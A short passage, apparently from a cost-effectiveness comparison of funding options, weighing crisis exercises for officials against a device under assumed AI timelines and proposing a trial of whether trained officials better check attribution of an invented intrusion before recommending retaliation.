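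The exercises' chance of success is the least certain number in the example. If strong AI is five years away and war counts triple, the device overtakes them for first place if that chance is below 17.5%. Before paying for the full programme, a funder could run a small trial in which some officials practise for a crisis and others do not, then give both groups a new invented intrusion a few months later. If the trained officials were no better at checking who was responsible before they recommended retaliation, the money should go to one of the other projects.
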